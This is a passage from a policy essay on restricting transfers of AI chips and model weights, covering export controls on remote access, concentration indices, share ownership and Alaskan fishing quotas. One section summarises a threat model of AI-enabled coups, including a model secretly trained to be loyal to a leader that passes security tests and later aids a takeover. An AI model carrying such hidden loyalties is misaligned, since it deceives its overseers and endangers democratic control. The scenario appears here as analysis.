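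The letter's legal basis was also a problem. The letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, but required a licence for foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but they know of no earlier case in which BIS used this ground against every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. The letter also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology, which fits the models better but still applies to exports, re-exports and in-country transfers.

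Other laws cover services directly. American sanctions on Russia, for example, extend to some cloud-based services, so they can apply whether or not a cloud company has "released" anything. But the statute behind those sanctions protects the exchange of "informational materials", and a chatbot's answers could well qualify. Legislators who want to restrict access would do better to name it in the law than to rely on older terms such as "release" or "transfer".

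Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export control statute and that the law protects the model and its answers as informational materials. It asked the court to cancel the directive and stop its enforcement. Commerce withdrew the directive a week later, so the government can now ask for dismissal because there is nothing left to cancel. Legion could reply that Commerce might issue the same directive again.

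### Rented chips in foreign data centres

The second case began with a gap in chip controls. In October 2023, BIS banned unlicensed exports of advanced chips to any country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule did not expressly cover a data centre in Malaysia that bought the chips for itself and rented them to a Chinese company. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, and data centres there sold computing power to China.

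In May 2025 BIS warned that supplying chips to a data centre that trains models for Chinese companies was a "red flag", because the models might serve military intelligence or help make weapons of mass destruction. A red flag obliges a seller to look more closely at a deal, but does not forbid it.

BIS announced a broader rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 15 November 2026, and it took effect four days later. Its stated aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). Suppliers need a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that it gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). The rule covers companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or in a country under a US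 arms embargo. The embargo list includes China, Russia, Iran and about twenty other countries.

TPP measures how fast a chip can do arithmetic, with more credit for longer numbers:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{multiply-and-add steps per second (in trillions)} \times \text{bits per number}$$

An H100 does about 990 trillion such steps a second with 8-bit numbers, which comes to 15,832 TPP. Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives just under 758, so a customer passes the threshold with 758 of these chips. Newer chips reach it sooner, according to National Law Review's estimates:

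| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to pass 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 Nvidia B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

This is a small amount of computing power by the standards of frontier AI. On the assumptions above for the 100,000-chip cluster, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to do 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in the old control on weights. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy more than twice as much computing power each year without a licence.

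A data centre's overall size doesn't matter for the threshold, so a site with 50,000 H100s that rents 500 of them to a Chinese company stays below it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the count as covering all access restricted companies receive, in which case two customers with 400 chips each would together pass the threshold. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) instead advises data centres to track computing power for each group of related customers. The difference matters a lot to a cloud company with many small Chinese customers.

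To stop companies from splitting an order between sites, BIS also adds up the TPP they rent across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities whose networks let them share work and copy data as one system, and a digital link is enough to qualify. If a Chinese company rents 400 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Thailand, they count as 12.7 million TPP together if the sites are linked, or 6.3 million at each site if they aren't.

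### A transfer in which nothing moves

The rule can also apply to chips installed before their use changes, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) confirms. Suppose a German data centre imports 2,000 H100s to serve European carmakers and, two years later, rents 800 of them to the Berlin subsidiary of a Chinese company. The chips stay in the same racks and have the same owner, but BIS treats the new use as a "transfer (in-country)", and the data centre needs a licence for it. The data centre would be responsible even if a previous owner had imported the chips.

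Data centres that already rented out this much computing power to restricted companies got 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition they would break by continuing without one. According to Morrison Foerster, the consequence given in the rule is "future export restrictions", so a data centre without a licence might at least find it harder to get more chips.

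Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation that the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. If a French laboratory rents 1,000 H100s in Norway and sells a Chinese bank access to its model, the supplier of those chips may need a licence. In the same rule, BIS removed its control on model weights but regulated some access to models through the chips that run them.

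The one exception is for systems that only rank, filter or suggest products and content, such as the recommendations on a shopping site. The supplier has to report these deals to BIS. A system that also writes product descriptions doesn't qualify, because it generates new content.

BIS added a separate licence requirement for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it thinks smugglers are likely to divert chips. The requirement applies regardless of how the buyer plans to use the chips. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt as long as the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies, while WilmerHale, Morrison Foerster and Katten list only the other five countries.

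The rule's country requirement lets an American data centre company import chips into Malaysia without a licence, but the remote-access control has no exemption for American owners, so the company still needs a licence if it rents too many of those chips to a Chinese customer. The remote-access control doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported and an in-country transfer can happen only in a foreign country. Under the text of the rule, a Chinese company could therefore rent 10,000 chips in Texas without a licence, but renting 1,000 in Norway would require one.

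### Whether BIS had the power to do this

The November rule has a firmer legal basis than the directive to Anthropic in one respect, because hardware does leave the United States and BIS has long restricted exports according to what the recipient will do with them. Requiring the buyer, at the time of sale, to agree not to rent the chips to certain companies looks much like earlier controls on end use. BIS had already set a similar condition in January 2026, when *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) required screening against unauthorised remote access for certain chip licences.

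BIS has a weaker legal basis for regulating the rental itself. WilmerHale finds it unclear whether the statute lets BIS restrict a service that a foreign company provides with chips it already has. BIS itself earlier advised that computing power supplied as a service fell outside the regulations.

BIS also claims that much of this trade was already illegal. In its view, the words "for an entity" in the 2023 rule always covered chips in a third country if a Chinese company bought them or used more than half of the data centre's computing power. This older test is based on share instead of quantity. A data centre with 600 H100s that rents 400 to a Chinese company fails it, because the customer uses two-thirds of the capacity, even though 400 H100s are well under the new test's limit of 12 million TPP. Renting 1,000 H100s out of 10,000 would exceed that limit but pass the older test.

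Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deals contestable, and the May 2025 guidance somewhat supports that view. If the 2023 rule already required a licence when a Chinese company was the main remote user, it is odd that BIS described training for such companies as a red flag rather than telling suppliers they needed one.

The Remote Access Security Act would amend the export control statute to give BIS explicit power to regulate remote access to controlled items, including chips in the cloud. The House of Representatives passed it by a large majority in January 2026, as Li reported in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, but it had not become law by 18 November. BIS had lobbied for the bill, which makes it harder for BIS to argue that it already has this power. A court might not give the lobbying much weight, since agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm a power that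 they believe they have.

### Where a limit on concentration could draw the line

Chinese companies' use of data centres in South-East Asia shows how easily renting can replace buying. Companies would also rent instead of buying under a domestic rule that banned sales of large clusters but ignored leases. A laboratory with 100,000 chips could not sell them to its largest rival, but could lease it all of them for five years. The rival would choose every job the chips ran, and much faster chips would probably be available by the end of the lease. OpenAI already relied almost entirely on rented chips at the end of 2025.

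Treating all access as a transfer would cover too much. A hospital that rents eight chips to analyse scans would receive a transfer of frontier compute, as would a student who asks a chatbot about chemistry. Even with BIS's threshold, customers far below it are affected. Suppliers must obtain information about who owns a data centre's customers, and if the data centre can't or won't provide it, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. Katten therefore recommends that data centres ask customers what they will use the chips for, forbid resale to restricted companies and keep the right to audit. A German carmaker may have to explain who owns it and what it will use the chips for, even though nobody suspects it of wrongdoing.

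A limit on concentration could use a much higher threshold than BIS does. BIS wants to keep even modest amounts of computing power from particular countries, but a few hundred chips aren't enough to dominate anyone. A threshold of one percent of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025 would be 200,000 H100-equivalents, about 260 times the BIS threshold. All five leading developers that Epoch AI tracked were above that level, and the hospital would be far below it.

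BIS's rules against splitting would need some changes. Whether data centres are linked matters when the concern is a single training run, which needs many chips working together. When the concern is accumulation, the customer's total matters even if the sites aren't linked. A laboratory that rents 150,000 chips from each of four unconnected cloud companies can use 600,000 chips, even if it can't train one model on all of them. No single cloud company would know the total, so the laboratory would have to report its rentals to someone who could add them up. The share test that BIS reads into its 2023 rule would be little use for measuring accumulation, since a laboratory could rent a third of every large data centre in the country without being the main user of any of them.

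Legislators would also have to decide whether rented chips count toward the owner's total, the user's, or both. If they counted only toward the owner's, OpenAI could rent without limit, and if they counted only toward the user's, Microsoft could own any number of chips as long as it rented them out. Counting them toward both best reflects who controls them in practice, because OpenAI chooses the jobs and Microsoft can cut off the supply. Rented chips would then be counted twice, which would distort a Herfindahl-Hirschman index but not a cap on each holder. The definition of an in-country transfer in export law doesn't settle the question, because it covers only transfers within a foreign country and most AI compute is in the United States.

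Access to models needs a different test for what counts as a transfer. Even when a business sends a million prompts a day, the developer sets the rules, can change the model and can end the contract, so there is little reason to count ordinary prompting as a transfer of control. Requiring a licence for prompts could also concentrate power in whoever grants the licences. Commerce had that power over Mythos 5 in June 2026 and used it to favour a group of approved organisations.

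An exclusive contract is more like a sale. If a developer promised its best model to one bank and agreed to refuse all others, the bank would gain an advantage that no competitor could buy, even though the weights never left the developer's servers. A rule could cover such contracts, and any deal that puts a copy of the weights on the customer's machines, without covering the ordinary customers who lost access in June.

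## The argument that non-transferable control would limit concentration

A law could count mergers, long leases and exclusive contracts as transfers, restrict them all, and still leave one company with most of the world's frontier compute. The case for a transferability restriction as a limit on concentration of power rests on five premises:

1. Dangerous concentration would come about through transfers of chips or model weights.
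2. The restriction would stop those transfers.
3. Someone who wants a commanding share has no good substitute for buying it from another holder.
4. The distribution that the restriction freezes in place is acceptable.
5. Whoever approves exceptions does not gain the power that the restriction was meant to disperse.

The argument depends on all of these premises, but each can be partly true. A restriction that stopped only half of the dangerous transfers could still be worth having if it did little harm.

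### Five holders and four deals

Suppose five companies hold all the frontier compute, with 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 units out of 100. Their HHI is 2,250, already above the threshold for high concentration. If the two largest companies merge, the new one has 55 units and the index rises to 3,750. An outright ban on transfers prevents this if it covers the sale of companies as well as chips.

Now suppose the ban is in force and the largest company orders 50 units of new chips while the others buy none. It then has 80 units out of 150:

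$$\text{HHI} = 10{,}000 \times \frac{80^2 + 25^2 + 20^2 + 15^2 + 10^2}{150^2} \approx 3{,}444$$

The purchase of 50 new units raises the index by about four-fifths as much as the merger would have, and a purchase of 62 would raise it by the same amount as the merger. Legislators can't simply extend the ban to new chips, because chipmakers would then have to keep every chip they make.

This example is extreme because only one company grows. If the other four also bought 50 units between them, in proportion to what they already had, the largest would have 40 percent and the index would be about 2,592.

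A ban also blocks deals that would spread compute. If the largest company sold half of its original 30 units to a newcomer, the index would fall from 2,250 to 1,800.

Two narrower rules would allow that sale. One is a cap that bars anyone from acquiring chips that would take their holding above, say, 35 percent. The other lets companies sell only to smaller holders. If "smaller" means smaller before the sale, the company with 25 units may buy all 30 of the largest company's units, creating the same 55-unit holder as the merger. The law should instead require the buyer to hold less after the sale than the seller held before it. The rule then allows exactly those sales that lower the index.

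| Deal | HHI afterwards | Outright ban | Cap of 35 percent | Sales to smaller holders only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two largest merge | 3,750 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| The largest buys 50 units of new chips | 3,444 | Allowed | Blocked after about 8 units, if the cap counts new chips | Allowed |
| The largest sells half its stock to a newcomer | 1,800 | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| The two smallest merge | 2,550 | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |

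A merger of the two smallest companies raises the index but might be good for competition. If 10 units are too few to train a frontier model and 25 are enough, the merger, which only the cap allows, adds a serious competitor.

The cap is also the only one of these rules that can stop a company from growing through new chips. A cap that does this limits a company's size however it grows, so the restriction on transfers becomes a minor part of the rule. It would also force a company whose models people prefer to stop expanding at 35 percent until its competitors grew, and some of its customers would have to wait or use a worse model.

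### Seizures of power that involve no sale

Market shares only roughly indicate whether anyone could impose their will on everyone else. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, addresses that danger more directly. It argues that sufficiently advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a state, including an established democracy. It describes three ways AI would make this easier, and transfers play a small part in all of them.

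Anyone planning a coup has so far needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and their refusal could stop it. A head of state who replaced them with AI systems loyal only to him would not need their cooperation. The government could run those systems on chips it already had. Buying the models from a developer could count as a transfer of weights, but a regulator would probably approve the purchase because it would look like ordinary government procurement.

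The leader of an AI project could also train a model to be secretly loyal to him and then supply it to the armed forces. Davidson and his co-authors give the example of military robots that pass security tests and later carry out a coup. The army receives the weights but only believes that it controls the model. A regulator who had to approve the deal might demand a test for hidden loyalties, which would be useful if such a test worked, but checking how much compute the army already had would not detect them.

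Finally, a few senior people in an AI company or a government could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for strategy, persuasion, weapons development and hacking. This requires no transfer. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers share frontier systems with several stakeholders, and that governments obtain AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Strict limits on licensing weights would make both harder.

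Transfers can still make a later seizure of power easier. Exclusive access is most dangerous when nobody else has a comparable system, and a company can get into that position by buying every other company that has one. Bostrom (2025) describes how this could happen in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can). In one version of his model, a single company, "AGI Corp", buys its competitors and merges them into its own project. Official backing lets it raise money cheaply, and the government agrees not to enforce antitrust law against it.

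Bostrom includes the single-company version because a company with a large lead could pause for safety work without a less careful competitor overtaking it. He takes no position on whether one company is better than several. A transfer ban would block that version unless the government exempted the company it had chosen.

The record so far gives the premise less support. The five hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute grew by eight percentage points in less than two years, even though none of them merged with another. SpaceX's purchase of xAI moved a very large stock of chips in a single deal, but Elon Musk was in charge before and after. Transfers matter most if a few strong developers are already close to dominance and one of them can buy the rest.

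### Taking control without the holder's consent

To stop transfers, regulators would have to detect violations, which is much harder for weights than for chips. But even perfect enforcement would leave two gaps.

A chief executive can gain control of a company's chips without acquiring shares, by appointing loyal directors or by no longer telling the board what the models are doing. The law could count some of these moves as changes of control, but a regulator would rarely learn of them in time.

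A government can also nationalise the company. Bostrom considers this a serious risk because he expects that an AGI company could make enormous profits, matter greatly to national security and employ few people, which would make it a tempting target. A ban on sales would not prevent this, because the legislature that passed the ban could also pass a nationalisation law.

One defence he suggests works on the chips themselves. Each of *M* countries receives a cryptographic key and uses it to send regular signed messages to the data centres, which keep running only while messages arrive from at least *N* countries. With nine countries and *N* set at four, any six could stop the chips by withholding their messages, but five could not. A government that seized the data centres might therefore be unable to use them.

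This limits what the new holder can do with the chips, which a rule about sales can't do. But it gives foreign governments new power over a company's chips. It also works only if the government that has seized the buildings can't remove the switch. Bostrom also suggests keeping data centres and model weights in several countries, so that no single government could seize everything. A transfer restriction that stopped developers from storing weights abroad would rule out this defence.

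### Substitutes for buying from a competitor

New chips are the most obvious substitute for a competitor's used cluster. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Broadcom takes less than five days to ship Google TPUs with the computing power of a 100,000-H100 cluster. A company that can order from Broadcom or Nvidia has little need for used chips, especially since the next generation will usually be faster.

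However, so few companies make the memory and do the packaging for new chips that even a buyer with enough money can't double its holding quickly. An existing cluster also comes with a building and a supply of electricity, so during a shortage a merger could be by far the fastest way to expand. A ban would force the company to wait for new chips, which would give competitors time to respond and legislators time to act. This may be the most realistic benefit of the ban, but it shrinks as the total stock grows. If the world's compute doubled every year, the chips covered by a ban on the day it began would be a quarter of the total after two years.

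Model weights have more substitutes. A company with enough chips can train its own model, distil someone else's, or start from published weights. None of these is a perfect substitute if the best model is far ahead of the rest, but in that case its developer is unlikely to sell the weights.

Hiring can also replace a merger. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection, including two of its three founders, and paid for a licence to its models without buying the company. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that it could treat the arrangement as a merger, then allowed it. A transfer restriction could likewise cover a licence combined with mass hiring. It could hardly stop researchers from changing jobs one at a time, and a law that did would tie them to the companies whose power it was meant to limit.

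### The distribution that a ban would preserve

Whether today's distribution of AI compute is acceptable depends partly on whether one looks at companies or countries. The HHI for ownership by company is probably below the threshold for high concentration, so someone who fears that a single company will pull ahead could reasonably be content to keep things as they are. The HHI by country is far above that threshold. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites 2025 data from Epoch AI showing that the United States has roughly three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China has about 15 percent. Those two shares alone give an HHI of about 5,850, somewhat higher than the estimate from customs records.

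The rest of the world has little compute to build on. Gomes also cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins of cloud regions, the locations where cloud companies offer their services. Only 39 countries had a public cloud region, and 30 of those offered GPUs, the chips used for most AI work. China and the United States together had 49 regions with GPUs, and all other countries together had 52. The count doesn't measure how many chips each region has, so it probably understates the gap. Lehdonvirta and his colleagues divide the world into a "Compute North" with chips suited to training, a "Compute South" with chips suited to running models, and a "Compute Desert" with neither.

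Gomes argues that published weights are one of the main ways for countries without frontier compute to gain AI capacity. These countries can download a small version of a model, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to local needs. If governments restrict access to weights, they have to rely on foreign cloud companies or unsupervised suppliers. Gomes is criticizing restrictions meant to improve safety, but his argument applies at least as well to restrictions meant to limit concentration, because they would make these countries more dependent on the largest companies.

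The price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to figures Gomes takes from Stanford's AI Index. Falling prices might solve the problem without any transfers, but he gives four reasons for caution. Costs have fallen most steeply for running models that someone else has trained. The compute for advanced training is still becoming more concentrated. A country that gets cheap answers from a foreign company's model still depends on that company. Cheaper models also make it easier for people to remove safeguards and run the modified models without supervision.

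The objections to freezing today's distribution are strongest against an outright ban. A law could exempt publication and allow sales to smaller holders, which would let the distribution become more equal but not less. It would also need to exempt court-ordered sales, because an antitrust court could break up the company with 80 units in the example above only if others were allowed to receive the parts.

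### Who approves the exceptions

Every exemption needs someone to decide whether a deal qualifies. Sastry and colleagues warned that whoever decides where chips may go gains power, and the Commerce Department used its licensing power in June 2026 to choose which organisations could keep using Mythos 5. Bostrom mentions a much more drastic use of licensing. A government that wanted only one AGI project could make it illegal to run one without a licence, then license only the company it favoured. A licensing body set up to prevent a monopoly would therefore have most of the powers needed to create one.

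The power to refuse a sale is much weaker than control of the chips, because a regulator that blocks a merger does not get the cluster and can't choose what runs on it. Bostrom makes a similar point in favour of private companies under government oversight. He calls this a kind of "dual veto", since a project goes ahead only if both the company and the government accept it, whereas a nationalised project needs only the government's approval. A transfer regulator adds one more veto, over a narrower range of decisions.

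This defence holds as long as the regulator can only approve or reject a transfer, but if it can attach conditions, it can bargain. For example, a government might approve a merger on the condition that the company gives the president's office early access to its best model, which would give the government some control over how the model is used. Such a deal is dangerous when it is between a head of state and one friendly company, because each would remove a check on the other.

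A fixed rule leaves less to bargain over. Under a cap, or the rule that the buyer must end up with less than the seller had, the regulator mainly does arithmetic, which a court can check. The regulator would still need some discretion to estimate each company's holdings and decide which companies belong to the same owner. That second decision can matter a lot, as it does with SpaceX and xAI. An independent commission that had to publish its reasons would be safer for these decisions than a department answering to the president, but slower.

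### Spreading ownership through tradable shares

Bostrom's open global investment model aims to limit concentration of power through free trade in shares, whereas a transfer restriction is meant to do so by stopping trade in compute and model weights. One or more companies develop AGI, and investors all over the world, including governments and pension funds, can buy shares in them. The host government regulates the companies but promises not to nationalise them or impose punitive taxes.

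He expects this to limit concentration of power because property law is old and well tested, so it may hold up better under pressure than an institution designed for AGI. Shareholders would also have a reason to oppose a seizure of the company, particularly if they were rich or influential. Rival countries could gain some of the profits and votes by investing, which might make them a little less eager to race or to commit sabotage.

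He supports the claim about ownership with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. He puts the coefficient for global share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. He compares this with a project that the US government owns on behalf of its citizens, each with an equal stake. Americans are 4.2 percent of the world's population and everyone else would own nothing, so the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. On this measure, ownership through widely traded shares would be very unequal, but slightly less so than under American nationalisation.

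The comparison is fair for money but less useful for control, because shares can carry different numbers of votes. Bostrom's illustration has three classes, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If the founders had 1 percent of the shares, all in the top class, and everyone else had the lowest class, the founders would have 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom would prefer both profits and votes to be widely spread, but real companies often keep votes in a few hands. After SpaceX sold shares to the public in 2026, Elon Musk still had 84 percent of the votes.

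Even where each share has one vote, many owners leave the voting to fund managers. Bostrom cites a 2017 estimate that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in large American companies. He compares these owners to citizens who delegate power to elected politicians. The comparison is imperfect, because people usually choose a fund for its cost and returns rather than for how it will vote.

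Bostrom's model conflicts with a transfer restriction less than it first appears to. Investors can trade small stakes every day without changing who controls the company, so a restriction on chip transfers that includes a change-of-control clause would not affect most of that trade. Bostrom also suggests transfer restrictions of his own. He proposes a cap on each country's ownership, at perhaps 20 percent of the company, and an eligible-holder rule under which only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could buy the shares with more votes.

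The restriction conflicts with Bostrom's model mainly over whether a leading company may buy its competitors, which the single-company version allows. In any version, the restriction would make shares less attractive, because investors usually pay less for a company that can't sell its main assets or itself. It would also hurt companies that borrow against their chips. Shareholders with less to lose would have less reason to defend the company against a government that wants to seize it, so the restriction would weaken one of the checks Bostrom relies on.

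### An equal share of compute for everyone

On the All-In podcast in May 2024, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested spreading compute among people instead of companies. He called the idea "universal basic compute", after universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People* quotes him as wondering about a future in which "everybody gets like a slice of GPT-7's compute". He said people could use their slice, "re-sell it" or donate it to cancer research. Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* (2024) presented this as help for people struggling financially.

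Altman has returned to the idea several times. In his February 2025 post *Three Observations*, he wrote that OpenAI was open to giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget". eWeek's *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild* summarises a later version, in which every person would get an equal share of the world's AI capacity and could use it, sell it or pool it with others.

If the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 were split among 8 billion people, each person's share would be 0.002 of an H100, or just under three minutes a day on one chip. To match the compute OpenAI was using at the time, a buyer would need the shares of about 870 million people.

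If people could sell their shares, a buyer might well manage that. Most people have no use for three minutes of chip time and would rather have the money, and the large AI developers could pay the most for it. The developers would end up with roughly as much of the compute as they have now but would have paid the public for it, so the scheme would share income without dispersing control.

People might sell their shares of compute even if they feared what the buyer would do. One share adds almost nothing to the buyer's power, so an owner who refuses to sell loses the money without protecting anyone. In Calabresi and Melamed's pollution example, neighbours face the same difficulty when each hopes that the others will pay the polluter to stay away. This reasoning is also a common argument against letting people sell their votes, and it is probably the best argument for making shares of compute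 non-transferable.

If selling shares of compute were banned, unused shares would go to waste, and nobody could combine enough of them for a large project. A cancer laboratory that needed 1,000 H100s for a month would need the shares of 500,000 people. A rule that allowed gifts but not sales would let people pool their shares this way, as Altman's example requires, but an AI company could then effectively buy compute by offering a free subscription to everyone who donated their share to it.

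A compromise would be to make the right to a share permanent and non-transferable, but let people sell each month's compute separately. A buyer who gathered a great deal of compute one month could lose it the next, but in practice only if hundreds of millions of people stopped selling to that buyer at about the same time. A cap on how much any one buyer could collect would be more reliable, and it would still let people sell to someone else.

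Whichever rule applied, the chips would presumably stay in data centres owned by companies like Microsoft and Google. These companies could cut people off unless the law required them to provide service, so a share of compute would let people use the chips but give them only limited control.

In 2026, according to the newsletter writer Weeks, Altman favoured "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else". Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) describes a framework associated with President Trump and OpenAI, under which AI companies would voluntarily donate shares to the federal government to start a "Public Wealth Fund". Some industry sources guessed that the stakes would be between 1 and 5 percent. A ban on selling the donated shares would prevent private investors from buying the public's stake, but a fund with 5 percent of a company's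 votes could not overrule a founder with a majority.

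## What transfer limits did to concentration in other fields

No government has restricted transfers of chips or model weights to limit concentration of power, so evidence on how such a rule would work must come from other assets. Alaska's fishing quotas and the shares of its Native corporations have had transfer limits for decades. Russia's privatisation vouchers had none, which makes them a useful comparison. Founders' shares that carry extra votes often lose them when the founder sells.

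### Fishing quotas in Alaska

By the early 1990s so many boats fished for halibut off Alaska that the season lasted only a few days, and some openings were as short as 24 hours. In 1995 the federal government ended the race by introducing tradable quotas for halibut and sablefish. A quota share entitles its holder to a fixed percentage of the catch allowed in an area each year, with no end date. The council that designed the programme wanted some holders to sell and leave, because there were too many boats. But it also wanted to keep small boats and coastal towns in the business, so it limited trade in several ways:

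- Nobody may hold more than 0.5 to 1.5 percent of the quota, depending on the species and area, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Quota Share Use Caps And Vessel IFQ Caps* (2025).
- Most quota is tied to a class of boat, by length.
- Some quota comes in blocks that holders can sell only whole. eCFR's *Limitations on use of QS and IFQ*, from the online edition of the federal regulations, limits a person to three halibut blocks or two sablefish blocks in an area.
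- Most quota holders have to be on board while the crew catches their fish, and new buyers need 150 days' experience as crew.

The caps are very low. If every sablefish holder reached the 1 percent limit, there would be 100 holders and an HHI of 100. A cap of *c* percent on every holder keeps the index at or below 100*c*, because no holder's squared share can exceed *c* times that share. The ceiling for sablefish is a little higher, since people who received more than the cap in the original free distribution may keep the excess.

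NOAA Fisheries' *Changes in Halibut QS Holdings between Initial Issuance and Currently Issued* counts the people and companies that hold quota. The figures for boats come from a 20-year review by Szymkowiak, Marrinan and Kasperski, *The Pacific Halibut, Hippoglossus stenolepis, and Sablefish, Anoplopoma fimbria, Individual Fishing Quota Program*.

| Fishery | Holders at first issue | Holders at end of 2024 | Change in holders | Change in active boats, to 2014 |
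|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halibut | 4,831 | 2,223 | −54% | −73% |
| Sablefish | 1,055 | 810 | −23% | −67% |

Both fisheries consolidated despite the limits, but they still had hundreds or thousands of holders. Szymkowiak and colleagues do not attribute all of the change to the programme. Falling catch limits, for example, gave holders a reason to pool their quota on fewer boats.

The review also shows why one measure of concentration may not be enough. After the programme's first several years, the Gini coefficient showed revenue spread more evenly among sablefish boats than before the programme, yet the HHI was higher. This can happen because the HHI depends on the number of boats as well as on how evenly revenue is spread among them. If a fleet shrinks from four boats with equal revenue to two with equal revenue, the HHI doubles from 2,500 to 5,000 while the Gini coefficient stays at 0.

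At least one of the limits clearly affected who caught the fish. When the council later allowed holders to use quota for the largest boats on smaller ones, mid-sized boats landed about a third of it. The programme did less to help remote communities. Those without a road or an airport took in about 25 percent of the halibut and 45 percent of the sablefish before 1995, but almost none by the late 2000s.

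### Owners who stay ashore

The rule requiring owners to be on board was meant to keep quota with working fishermen, but it let most of those who received quota in the original distribution hire a skipper instead. The exemption applied to the person rather than the quota, so they could also buy more quota and have a hired skipper fish it.

In 1995 hired skippers landed 13 percent of the halibut and 12 percent of the sablefish. By 2014 they landed 38 percent of the halibut, down from a peak of 46 percent in 2010, and 55 percent of the sablefish. The quota holder usually kept 50 to 60 percent of the revenue, and the skipper paid the boat's costs and the crew out of the rest. Szymkowiak and colleagues think these arrangements can amount to leasing, which the programme otherwise mostly forbids. They also mention anecdotes of later quota buyers who ride along but do no fishing.

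The original recipients also had the advantage of getting their quota for free. Newcomers had to buy it, and prices rose substantially from the early to mid-2000s. Newcomers have together held more than half of the quota since about 2010, but the rate of new entry has fallen considerably. In 2015 the average original recipient still had 21 percent more halibut quota and 55 percent more sablefish quota than the average newcomer.

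### What the fishing limits cost

Kroetz, Sanchirico and Lew (2015), in *Efficiency Costs of Social Objectives in Tradable Permit Programs*, estimated the cost of the boat classes and the blocks. The price of permanent quota reflects the profit buyers expect from it in all future years. Some quota had few restrictions, so they compared its price with that of restricted quota, allowing for differences between areas, years and seasons. Multiplying the price gap per pound by the number of restricted pounds gives the total cost.

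The least restricted halibut quota sold for $2.63 a pound more than quota for the largest class of ordinary fishing boats. Boats of the same length and type landed fish under both, so the gap mostly reflects other freedoms, such as leasing the quota out or owning it through a company. The least restricted quota sold for $5.24 a pound more than quota tied to the smallest boats. The restrictions reduced the present value of the halibut fishery's profits by about $117 million, or 25 percent, and the sablefish fishery's by $39 million, or 9 percent, calculated for 2011.

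The halibut figure is fairly uncertain, because only about 50 of the 4,870 halibut sales, or 1 percent, were of the least restricted class. The estimate also leaves out the ownership caps, which Kroetz and colleagues set aside because there is evidence that fishermen get around them. It therefore measures the cost of protecting small boats and keeping many of them at work, and provides little evidence about the cost of stopping one holder from becoming dominant. A cap that few holders reach could cost much less. Ho found similar evidence in Norway, where fishing became cheaper after the government made permits tradable in the 2000s.

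Fishing quotas are a better model for dividing a fixed total than for governing chips. Regulators set the fleet's total catch, so a holder's share can grow only if someone else's shrinks, whereas a laboratory can grow by ordering new chips. The quota caps can be low enough to prevent dominance only because a tiny share of the catch can still support a business. A 1 percent cap on chips would have cut all five leading AI developers far below the compute they used at the end of 2025. An 18 percent cap would keep the HHI for compute below 1,800 and would have required no laboratory to shrink. The comparison is weaker still for weights, because a laboratory that sells them can keep a copy, while a fisherman who sells quota no longer has it.

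### Shares in Alaska's Native corporations

In 1971 Congress settled the land claims of Alaska's indigenous peoples through the Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act (ANCSA), which gave almost a ninth of the state's land to companies they would own. A Government of Canada study of the settlement describes 12 regional corporations and more than 200 village corporations. Every Alaska Native alive at the time could enrol and get 100 shares in a regional corporation. Village residents got another 100 in a village corporation.

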